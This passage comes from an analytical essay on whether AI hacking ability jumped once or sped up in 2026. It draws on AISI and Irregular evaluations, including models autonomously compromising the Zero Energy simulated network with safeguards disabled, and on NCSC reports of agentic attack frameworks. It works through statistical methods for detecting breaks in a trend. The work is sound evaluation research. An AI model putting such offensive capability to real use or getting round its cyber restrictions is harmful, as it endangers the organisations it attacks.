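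Burnham's comparison means that November had more than six times as many reports as the monthly average for the previous six months. This is hard to interpret without the actual numbers, because it would be true whether there were 5 reports in those six months and 6 in November, or 500 and 600.

The NCSC attributes the autumn rise to widely available "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI models operate hacking tools and that developers originally built for authorised testing. This explanation has little to do with the skill that jumped in April. Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The weaknesses they exploit are not new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* gives examples such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, which require little or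 no exploit development. The NCSC also judged that the tools had changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks but gave typical attackers no new capability.

### Why attack counts lag behind ability

Most attackers can't use the best model on the day it comes out. The Decoder reported that roughly 50 companies had access to Mythos Preview. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in 2025. If that gap still holds, attackers who rely on open models would get one at Mythos Preview's level between October 2026 and February 2027. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The illegal resellers could shorten the delay. Any effect of April's jump on attacks would therefore mostly come after the period the NCSC's annual review covers, and the rise that began in September is a little early to be a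 result of it.

Someone with access also has to want to attack. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne counted more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believed about three-quarters of them had links to states. A state may keep a new ability in reserve until a conflict or use it quietly for spying, and a criminal who can log in with a leaked password doesn't need a better exploit.

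Better exploit development may matter most for vulnerabilities that are already public. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much real-world harm comes from flaws that a vendor has fixed but many users haven't yet patched. Attackers don't have to discover these flaws, so the harm depends heavily on how quickly they can build an exploit and how quickly users install the update. If defenders respond to more capable models by patching faster, attacks could stay level or fall.

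Victims also have to notice an attack and work out that AI was involved, which is often difficult. In late November, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took its online benefit and pension services down because of an attack. According to Martin (2026), *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, Prime Minister Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, then confirmed later in the same answer that the attack was AI-enabled. Downing Street would go no further than his first statement. Burnham didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment isn't a completed forensic finding.

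Speed is an imperfect clue that an attack used AI, because ordinary automated tools are fast too and an attacker can tell an AI agent to work slowly. The number of reports also depends on what victims are looking for. If AI-assisted attacks doubled while the share that victims detect, recognise as AI-assisted and report rose from 10% to 35%, reports would rise sevenfold, which would be enough for Burnham's comparison to hold. Recognition plausibly increased in November, when AI-assisted attacks were in the news and the NCSC published advice on spotting them.

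## Did later models return to the old trend or stay above it?

The strongest models still seemed to be ahead of the old trend in September. OpenAI's next model barely improved on GPT-5.5, but the one after that, GPT-6 Astra, was far stronger. It was roughly 7 to 11 months ahead of the old trend in September, compared with about 7 months for Mythos Preview in April. These estimates are based on tests of the models, because counts of real attacks are a poor guide to whether April's lead lasted, and they are too rough to show whether the lead grew.

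The old trend line came from AISI's narrow suite, which had almost no room left to measure stronger models, so much of the evidence here comes from Irregular, which tested several OpenAI models on three suites of its own. Atomic Challenges has short tasks with a single objective, and CyScenarioBench has multi-stage operations. In FrontierCyber, the newest suite, models pursue a goal against real, current software or hardware. It has no planted weaknesses or published solutions, so a model can't pass by remembering the answer.

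### Little change by June

By June, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Sol as only "slightly stronger than GPT-5.5". Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios on CyScenarioBench at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 hadn't solved. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe vulnerabilities that Sol found in real products. Each success cost about the same with Sol as with GPT-5.5, or slightly more.

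The average success rates on the Atomic Challenges also hardly changed. Irregular tested Sol with GPT-5.5 first and later compared it with GPT-6 Astra:

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | Sol, first report | Sol, later report | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

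Sol's scores differ by up to six points between the two reports, so small differences between models mean little. The first two skills were already close to the maximum in April. Evasion had plenty of room to improve but stayed just above 50% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. An attacker would need evasion on a well-defended network, and on this evidence progress on it didn't speed up.

Models were also nearing the maximum score on AISI's company-network range, "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported in July that Sol had the best result on it, ahead of Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the full simulation. Mythos Preview had already finished the range in six of ten attempts, so these scores can't show how much stronger either model was than Mythos Preview.

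GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Sol came out two months later and was only slightly better, so it was probably only one or two months ahead. In June, someone who followed only OpenAI's models could reasonably have concluded that progress was returning to the old trend.

It was too early to tell whether later models had returned to the old trend or stayed above it. A few months without a new record would be normal whether April's result was luck or ability grows in steps. If it was luck, the record should have stood until about November.

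### GPT-6 Astra in September

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra. Critical is the highest risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level for hacking. Crossing that threshold doesn't show how quickly hacking ability was growing.

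Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy (Sol's was 14%), 30% on medium ones (Sol's was 15%) and 39% on hard ones (Sol's was 17%). Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for models.

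On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Earlier models had been particularly weak at long operations. Irregular had found that Sol did worse on tasks that required consistent reasoning over a long period, and its *Model Evaluation* reported that the older GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the scenarios. A score of zero can't be used to calculate a slope, which leaves only two usable scores for a trend line.

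Comparisons across Irregular's reports also need care. In the first report, Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In the second, it solved 15% of a larger set, so comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's earlier 10% would exaggerate the improvement. Sol's average on CyScenarioBench barely changed, at 28% in one report and 27% in the other.

Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in exploit development, the skill ExploitGym tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website, gives OpenAI's ExploitGym score for GPT-6 Astra as 42.4%. In the original ExploitGym study, Mythos Preview scored 17% and GPT-5.5 scored 13%.

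The table converts these gains into months as before, with β at 1 and AISI's old doubling time of 4.7 months:

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra | Progress at the old rate | Time between the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Sol, 27% | 59% | 9 months | 2 to 3 months |
| FrontierCyber | Sol, 15% | 38% | 8 months | 2 to 3 months |
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.5, 13% | 42% | 11 months | Just over 4 months |
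| ExploitGym | Mythos Preview, 17% | 42% | 8 months | 5 months |

Progress looks extremely fast in the first two rows partly because Sol was a weak starting point. Starting from April is fairer. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of trend then, and Sol was nearly its equal. If Astra added 8 or 9 months of progress in a little over four months, it was 7 or 8 months ahead of trend in September. The ExploitGym results give a longer lead of about 9 months measured from GPT-5.5, or 10 to 11 months measured from Mythos Preview.

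These numbers are hard to explain as ordinary scatter, but they don't show which of the other two readings is right. If Astra was 7 or 8 months ahead, the frontier horizon had kept growing at about the old rate, or slightly faster, from the higher level it reached in April. If Astra was 10 or 11 months ahead, the horizon had doubled about every 2.7 months since April.

The evidence for the shorter lead is somewhat better. OpenAI may have run ExploitGym under different conditions from the original study, and Astra may have seen some of the public vulnerabilities in training. noze reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The new version may be harder, but memorization could explain part of the difference. FrontierCyber avoids most of this problem because many of its challenges require a model to find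 a weakness that nobody has reported.

But even the shorter lead depends on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.5, which has an interval of 1 to 5 months, and on the assumption that Irregular's suites measure the same ability as Epoch AI's index. If β is nearer 0.77, all the progress figures in the table rise by about 30%, so the shorter lead becomes about 10 months too.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI published its hardest test, Zero Energy, on 1 December. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy did not.

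The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. According to Help Net Security, its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by submitting a protected form of the administrator's password, but gave it no hints.

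AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6.2 Astra results come from a pre-release version that AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline describes the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long.

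The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had allowed up to 100 million on its earlier ranges, so at least half of the successful runs would have stayed within the old limit. Therefore, an unusually large token budget doesn't explain this model's success.

Some of the test conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse such requests.
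- The monitoring software worked automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A router error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most real organisations use cloud services to manage logins, and they have employees and old systems that can create further weaknesses. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

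The router error matters most for judging how hard the test was. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing the starting point as "a position of assumed compromise", meaning the models began as if someone had already broken through the outer defences. AISI plans to fix the error and to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside. The current results show much more about what the Astra models can do with internal access than about whether they could get it.

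AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI also thought the models' behaviour suggested abilities beyond those it had measured. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

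The Astra models may not be the first to do this kind of original research, though they may be much better at it. The earlier ranges had a planted route, so models had less need to do such research there. FrontierCyber had no planted route, and Sol had already found several unknown vulnerabilities on it and written its own tools to look for them.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's report that the model succeeded against a hardened network. The two organisations were probably testing different things. Many of Irregular's targets are single products with their production defences in place. A network has many machines and services, and an attacker needs only one workable route through them, even if each part is well protected. AISI's network, Zero Energy, also lacked Credential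 Guard and the latest updates.

### What Zero Energy adds to the trend

If Sol faced the same easier conditions as GPT-6 Astra, those conditions don't explain why Sol failed and Astra succeeded. The range therefore separates the two models clearly, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are, because scores can't go below zero or above 100%.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a fairly wide range of abilities. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all twelve about one time in twenty. If Sol also had twelve attempts, a true rate of 22% would produce twelve failures about as often. On the usual conversion, going from 22% to 78% takes 17 months of progress at the old rate. It takes only about 7 months if the attack is a chain of 32 equally hard steps and the model gets two independent tries at each. Nobody planted a route through Zero Energy, so it has no fixed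 number of steps. Neither figure is therefore a real estimate, but the difference between them shows how much the answer depends on how the test is assumed to be structured.

Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so their success rates can't show which is more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra took 64% less time and cost 61% less than the earlier one, a large gain in about two and a half months. This makes attacks cheaper, but it can't be converted into a longer time horizon. The cost also depends on OpenAI's price per token.

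Zero Energy also has no results for models from before the summer. According to AISI, as cited in the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (cursdeguvernare.ro), no publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones" before April. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, completed Zero Energy, a much harder range, in every uninterrupted run. This is good evidence that ability rose a lot between April and September, but the two ranges have no common scale, so we can't tell whether the rise was faster than the 4.7-month trend.

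According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September, so the prediction was wrong by at least four months. A failed prediction is better evidence than general surprise because it is about a specific test and date. But AISI had to predict both how fast models would improve and how hard its new range would be, and the router error made the range easier than AISI had planned.

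AISI also said that progress in 2026 had outpaced its forecasts even though it kept raising them during the year. After a one-off jump, a forecaster who raised the starting level and kept the old growth rate should soon be right again. We'd expect forecasts to keep falling short if AISI kept underestimating the growth rate, but this could also happen after a single jump if AISI was too cautious each time it raised them. The misses support a faster trend, though how strongly depends on what AISI predicted and when.

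This is probably the best support for AISI's statement that nothing suggests the acceleration since April will slow. But OpenAI's results over the period were less regular than "acceleration" implies. Sol was almost no improvement on GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra was a large improvement on Sol. After two jumps with a pause between them, another pause could easily come next.

The NCSC's phrase "a major step change" sounds more like a single jump, but the summary of the same post refers to "unrelenting progress", so the agency wasn't predicting that progress would now return to its old rate. It was concerned with what organisations should do about the new level. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. He also warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or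 evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which is sensible whether or not progress returns to its old rate.

### Did rivals catch up?

Anthropic had expected competitors to need 6 to 18 months to catch up, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. Sol was ahead of Mythos 5 on AISI's company-network range by July, and GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Mythos Preview by September. This suggests that Anthropic did not discover something in April that other companies lacked, because its lead should then have lasted or grown. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Companies that make similar improvements at about the same time would then make similar gains in hacking.

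OpenAI's results make it unlikely that the jump was specific to Anthropic, but they fit a single industry-wide jump and a faster trend equally well. The September gain could likewise be specific to OpenAI, because all three models that AISI ran on Zero Energy came from OpenAI. AISI plans to test other companies' models on it. If those models also succeed, the gain was probably not specific to OpenAI.

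Open-weight models are a harder test of catch-up because their developers are often further behind. In July, AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on AISI's self-contained tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the cyber range "The Last Ones". AISI gives the range result less weight because there are few test scenarios. But the difference fits Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found the model strongest on short, well-defined tasks.

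The July comparison matched open models with closed ones released before April, so a shorter lag doesn't show whether open models were catching up with the April jump. Open developers could shorten their lag by release date while falling further behind the best closed models. If Opus 4.6 was on trend in February and Mythos Preview was at the level expected for November, GLM-5.2 was about nine months of progress behind Mythos Preview at the old rate, even though its lag by release date was only four months.

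The main test is how long open models take to match Mythos Preview. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, one would do so between August and November 2026, earlier than the 2025 lag suggested. The NCSC began to see more AI-driven attacks in September, within that period, but attributed the rise to new attack frameworks.

In December, Haigh cited AISI's finding that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones. If AISI had measured the lag again in the autumn, open models had by then reached the level of closed models from mid-2026, and so had matched April's jump. If Haigh was relying on the summer comparison, the figure adds no new evidence on whether they had matched it.

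Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. His estimate of how far open models trail closed ones implies a match for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and March, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and May. The date matters to defenders partly because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

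## How could the readings be told apart?

GPT-6 Astra's estimated lead of 7 to 11 months in September fits both a one-off jump and a faster trend. The two readings' forecasts differ more each month, so results from a few more models could show which is right, provided the tests can still measure models that strong.

### Three forecasts that can fail

Suppose a model is 7 months ahead of a 4.7-month doubling trend in April 2026. If its lead was ordinary scatter, later models should be 0 months ahead on average. After a one-off jump, they should stay near 7. If the doubling time has dropped to 2.5 months, each calendar month brings 4.7/2.5, or about 1.9, months of progress at the old rate. The lead then grows by about 0.9 months each month and reaches 11.4 by September. The horizons in the table start from the earlier example, in which the old trend predicted 40 minutes for 7 April:

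| Reading | Months ahead, September 2026 | 80% horizon, September 2026 | Months ahead, April 2027 | 80% horizon, April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scatter | 0 | 1.4 hours | 0 | 3.9 hours |
| One-off jump | 7 | 3.9 hours | 7 | 11 hours |
| Faster trend | 11.4 | 7.5 hours | 17.6 | 52 hours |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead was 3 to 13 months, which includes both 7 and 11.4. A single September model would not be enough to tell a one-off jump from a faster trend if its lead were measured no more precisely than that. The April lead is uncertain too. A September lead of 11 months would suggest a faster trend if the April lead was really 7 months, but a one-off jump if it was really 11.

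An interval that wide corresponds to a standard error of about 3 months. If models also typically land within a factor of 1.5 of the trend, their scatter adds nearly 3 months, and the combined error is about 4 months per model. With n models at each of two dates, the error in the change between them is 4 × √(2/n). The table shows how many models an analyst would need for the two forecasts to differ by two standard errors:

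| Second date | Difference between the forecasts | Models needed in April and again at the second date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 4.4 months | 7 |
| December 2026 | 7.0 months | 3 |
| April 2027 | 10.6 months | 2 |

Even with this many models, the chance of a clear result is only about 50%, and raising it to 80% takes roughly twice as many. Ruling out scatter is easier because the forecasts then differ by the full 7 months, so two later models can be enough.

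Irregular's CyScenarioBench shows how misleading one later model can be. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that its results are comparable between developers. The table assumes that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead and converts the other success rates into months as before, with β at 1:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Average success rate | Months ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 29% | 7 (assumed) |
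| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 17% | Less than 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 37% | About 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early summer | 27% | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 59% | 10 to 11 |

Taken alone, Opus 4.8 would suggest that April's result was scatter, Mythos 5 a one-off jump, and GPT-6 Astra a faster trend. Opus 4.8 is the least informative of the three because, like Opus 4.7 before it, it didn't move the frontier. A line through all five leads rises by about 0.9 months each month, which matches the faster-trend forecast, but the slope's standard error is more than 1, so a flat line fits nearly as well.

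An Anthropic test that combines finding and exploiting vulnerabilities gives similar results for two of these models. Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 77% and Opus 4.8 in 62%. On the same assumptions, Mythos 5 was about 6 months ahead, and Opus 4.8 was again less than 1 month ahead.

### Is one new score unusual?

To judge a single new score, a forecaster needs a prediction interval, the range in which a new model should fall if the old trend continues. Many charts instead show a confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in the position of the line. Let s be the typical distance of a model from the line, n the number of models in the fit, mᵢ their release dates, m̄ the average of those dates and m the date of the new model. The two standard errors are

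for the line: s√(1/n + (m − m̄)²/Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

for a new model: s√(1 + 1/n + (m − m̄)²/Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the new model's own scatter around the line. More data shrink the other terms but not this one, so a prediction interval stays wide even when the line is estimated precisely.

For example, eleven reasoning models set records on the general capabilities index before April 2026, according to Epoch AI's September table. A line fitted to their scores predicts 159.4 points for 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, which is 2.3 points higher. That gap is within the prediction interval of plus or minus 2.8 points, which is the right test for a single new score. An analyst who instead used the line's 95% confidence interval, plus or minus 1.4 points, would have wrongly announced a break from the trend.

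Later models fell on both sides of the line. Claude Fable 5 was 1.4 points above it in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each 1.2 points below it over the summer. But neither of those two set a record, and because the line is drawn through record-setting models, it runs slightly high for others.

Whether a jump in hacking ability stands out from the trend depends on how widely models scatter around the trend line. Suppose twelve models came out at equal intervals over 15 months, and the forecast is for two months after the last one. If models typically land within a factor of 1.25 of the line, the 95% prediction interval is plus or minus 4 months, and a model 7 months ahead of the trend is clearly unusual. If the typical factor is 1.5, the interval is plus or minus 7.3 months, and the same model falls just inside it.

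An analyst can avoid assuming that the scatter is normally distributed by comparing a new result with past forecast errors. For each earlier model, the analyst fits a line only to the models before it and records how far off the forecast was. Errors from one line fitted to all the models would be too small, because each model pulls the line towards itself. If nothing has changed, a new model has a 1 in 12 chance of beating its forecast by more than any of eleven earlier models did. The chance that two new models both do so is 1 in 78 if they are independent, but two models from the same company aren't.

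### A straight line, a step or a bend

With several new models, an analyst can compare whole curves. A step or a bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, because its extra parameters can follow the noise. Two common scores therefore add a penalty for each parameter. If RSS is the sum of the squared distances from the curve and k the number of parameters, then, apart from constants that don't affect the comparison,

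AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope. A step or a bend at a date fixed in advance has three, and searching for the date adds a fourth. With 15 AI models, a step has a lower BIC than a straight line if it reduces the squared error by at least about 17% when the date is fixed in advance, or about 30% when the analyst has to search for it. A step and a bend at the same date carry the same penalty, so the one with the smaller squared error has the lower BIC.

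Epoch AI used this method to test whether general AI progress had sped up. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record on its index. It compared a straight line with two segments that meet at a break date. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

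| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC difference of 5.2 gives an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or about 13.5 to 1, in favour of the break. BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily and gives 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled datasets, and the two-segment fit scored better on AIC in about 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. This is good but not overwhelming evidence of a break.

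The size and date of the break are much less certain. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI had eleven record-setting models from the 20 months after the fitted break, far more than anyone has for the same analysis of hacking results since April 2026.

Choosing the date after seeing the data also makes a false alarm more likely. Neighbouring dates give almost the same fit, so trying 5,000 dates amounts to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. But if the search is equivalent to even three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the overall chance is 14%. Epoch AI counted the date as a parameter, which corrects for part of this. Simulation is more reliable. The analyst generates thousands of straight-line series with the same release dates and scatter as the real data, searches each one for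 its best break, and counts how often the improvement in fit is as large as the real one.

People singled out April 2026 because the scores were high, so including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in a test would bias it toward finding a break. Testing only later models avoids this bias, because AISI had already asked in May whether a new trend had begun.

The shape of the fitted curve can also shift the estimated date of the break. Epoch AI's whole interval for the 2024 break lies before the first reasoning models came out in September of that year. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same puzzle about METR's data, where the faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024. This may be because two segments that have to meet can't show a jump. If the reasoning models brought a sudden rise, the best-fitting bend would start months earlier to reach the new level. According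 to the post, however, several models without built-in chain of thought are already on the faster trend, which this explanation doesn't account for.

Likewise, if hacking ability jumped once in April 2026, fitting a curve that can bend but not jump could make it look as if a faster trend had begun the previous winter. Analysts should therefore also try a curve that allows both a jump and a new slope, as Epoch AI did when it compared eight curves.

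That comparison tested how well each curve forecasts. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated. It also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve did best. A forecasting test is close to what defenders need, since a curve that fits the past well can still forecast badly.

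The only measure that showed no acceleration was WeirdML V2, a set of coding tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models. Acceleration can evidently show up in some skills and not others, so analysts should break a cyber index down by skill before drawing conclusions from its slope.

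Agreement between measures can also mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the 2024 acceleration on both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons could come from a shared measurement error, because benchmarks depend heavily on the models they are meant to measure. The same objection applies to hacking tests, since evaluators build harder ones when models saturate the old ones. Evaluators could help answer this objection by choosing a set of tasks in advance and keeping it unchanged.

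### How earlier forecasts did

Peters's June 2025 line starts at a six-minute horizon and doubles every five months, which gives about 17 minutes for early February 2026. Lyptus measured 3.1 and 3.2 hours for that month's best models, about eleven times as long. At face value, that puts the models 17 months ahead of his line, but the two studies' setups differed too much for this to be a fair test. His growth rate is easier to judge and held up well, since five months lies between AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months and Lyptus's of 5.7.

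AISI's trend lines can be tested more fairly because the suite, token cap and scaffold stayed the same. The eight-month estimate was public by December 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. The cautious estimate of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, about three hours, is 6.5 times the 27.5 minutes that the eight-month line gives for 7 April and 4.5 times the 40 minutes that the February line gives.

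Both lines were therefore much too low, unless AISI badly overestimated the lengths of its longest tasks. AISI didn't mean either line as a prediction, and it published the February line only after both new models had exceeded it, so outsiders can't check that line as a forecast. The suite is also saturated, so no one can use it to score either line on stronger models.

AISI's expectation about Zero Energy comes in several versions. One is the prediction that no 2026 model would solve it. Engadget quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as expecting the range "to hold for a lot longer". RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI itself said only that it had expected the range to stay difficult for some time. Only the prediction about 2026 models can be checked, because it gives a date, and it was wrong.

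Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. But AISI's own checks missed the router error that made the range easier. AISI could still get a fair answer, even in 2027, by running models released in 2026 on the corrected version.

These misses are all in the same direction, but there are fewer of them than there seem to be. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke from both of AISI's trend lines at once, so those two misses count as one. Failed forecasts also get more attention than successful ones.

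Such forecasts would be more informative if they included a probability. Without one, we can't tell whether AISI was confidently wrong or only a little too pessimistic about the models. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance that a 2026 model would solve Zero Energy would score 0.90, while one who gave 40% would score 0.36.

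A good question for forecasters would also specify the test conditions. One example is whether a model released by June 2027 by a company other than OpenAI will solve the corrected range from outside the network in at least five of ten runs, each costing no more than $500. A forecaster who believes in a faster trend should give this a higher probability than one who believes in a one-off jump, so the result would favour one of the two views.

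### Better tests and what they would cost

Longer tasks would do the most to separate a jump from a faster trend. For April 2027, the two forecasts in the example are 11 and 52 hours, while the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12. Evaluators would need tasks that run to 100 hours or more. Having three experts attempt each of 20 tasks that average 50 hours would take 3,000 hours of skilled work. At an invented rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $450,000, not counting task design or failed attempts. Timing experts on only some of the tasks would be cheaper but would bring back the errors that come from estimating the rest.

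Rerunning old and new models with the same scaffold and spending limit is far cheaper. An attempt at AISI's range "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts by each of ten models would cost about $8,500 at that price. The results would show how much of April's lead remains when spending is equal. Running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy would also put the April and September models on the same test, and twelve runs would cost about $5,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost. Getting access to the models is harder than covering these costs, because developers withdraw old models and switch off cyber safeguards only for selected testers.

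Partial scores would give more information from tests that evaluators have already run. On Zero Energy, they could show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to finishing. AISI could award points for controlling a first machine and then for each of the network's three sections. If AISI kept the logs, scoring them would take little more time than reading them. The points wouldn't translate directly into months of progress, but they would distinguish a model that stalled at the last section from one that never got started.

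Results from several companies would show whether the autumn gain was specific to OpenAI. They would also provide more statistical information than the same number of results from one company. If n models' deviations from the trend have a pairwise correlation of r, the models provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, three models from one company with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.5 independent models, compared with 2.5 for three models from different companies with a correlation of 0.1. The tests that AISI plans mainly require the other companies' cooperation.

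Adding active defenders to the tests would show whether the gains hold when someone is trying to stop the attack. Irregular's finding that evasion hardly changed between Sol and GPT-6 Astra gives reason to doubt that they would. But two people watching twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs of median length would work about 370 hours in total, which would cost $37,000 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, compared with about $2,000 for the model itself. An automated defender would be cheaper, but evaluators would have to keep using the same version, or later models would face a stronger opponent. Evaluators would also have to test older models, because no earlier results exist for comparison.

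Counts of discovered vulnerabilities can help tell the readings apart only if the search budget is held fixed. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 High and Critical vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. As with the spring figures, part of that rise could come from more searching.

A fair trial would give an old and a new model the same frozen copies of ten codebases and the same budget for each. At $20,000 per search, roughly what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, the 20 searches would cost $400,000. Experts would then have to check the reports without knowing which model wrote them, which could cost another $400,000 if there are many false alarms.

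The overlap between the two models' finds would also give a rough estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities. If one model finds 30, the other finds 40 and 20 are found by both, the usual estimate is 30 × 40/20, or 60. The true number is probably higher, because both models tend to find the easy ones. Such an estimate would have helped with curl, where nobody knew how many vulnerabilities were left.
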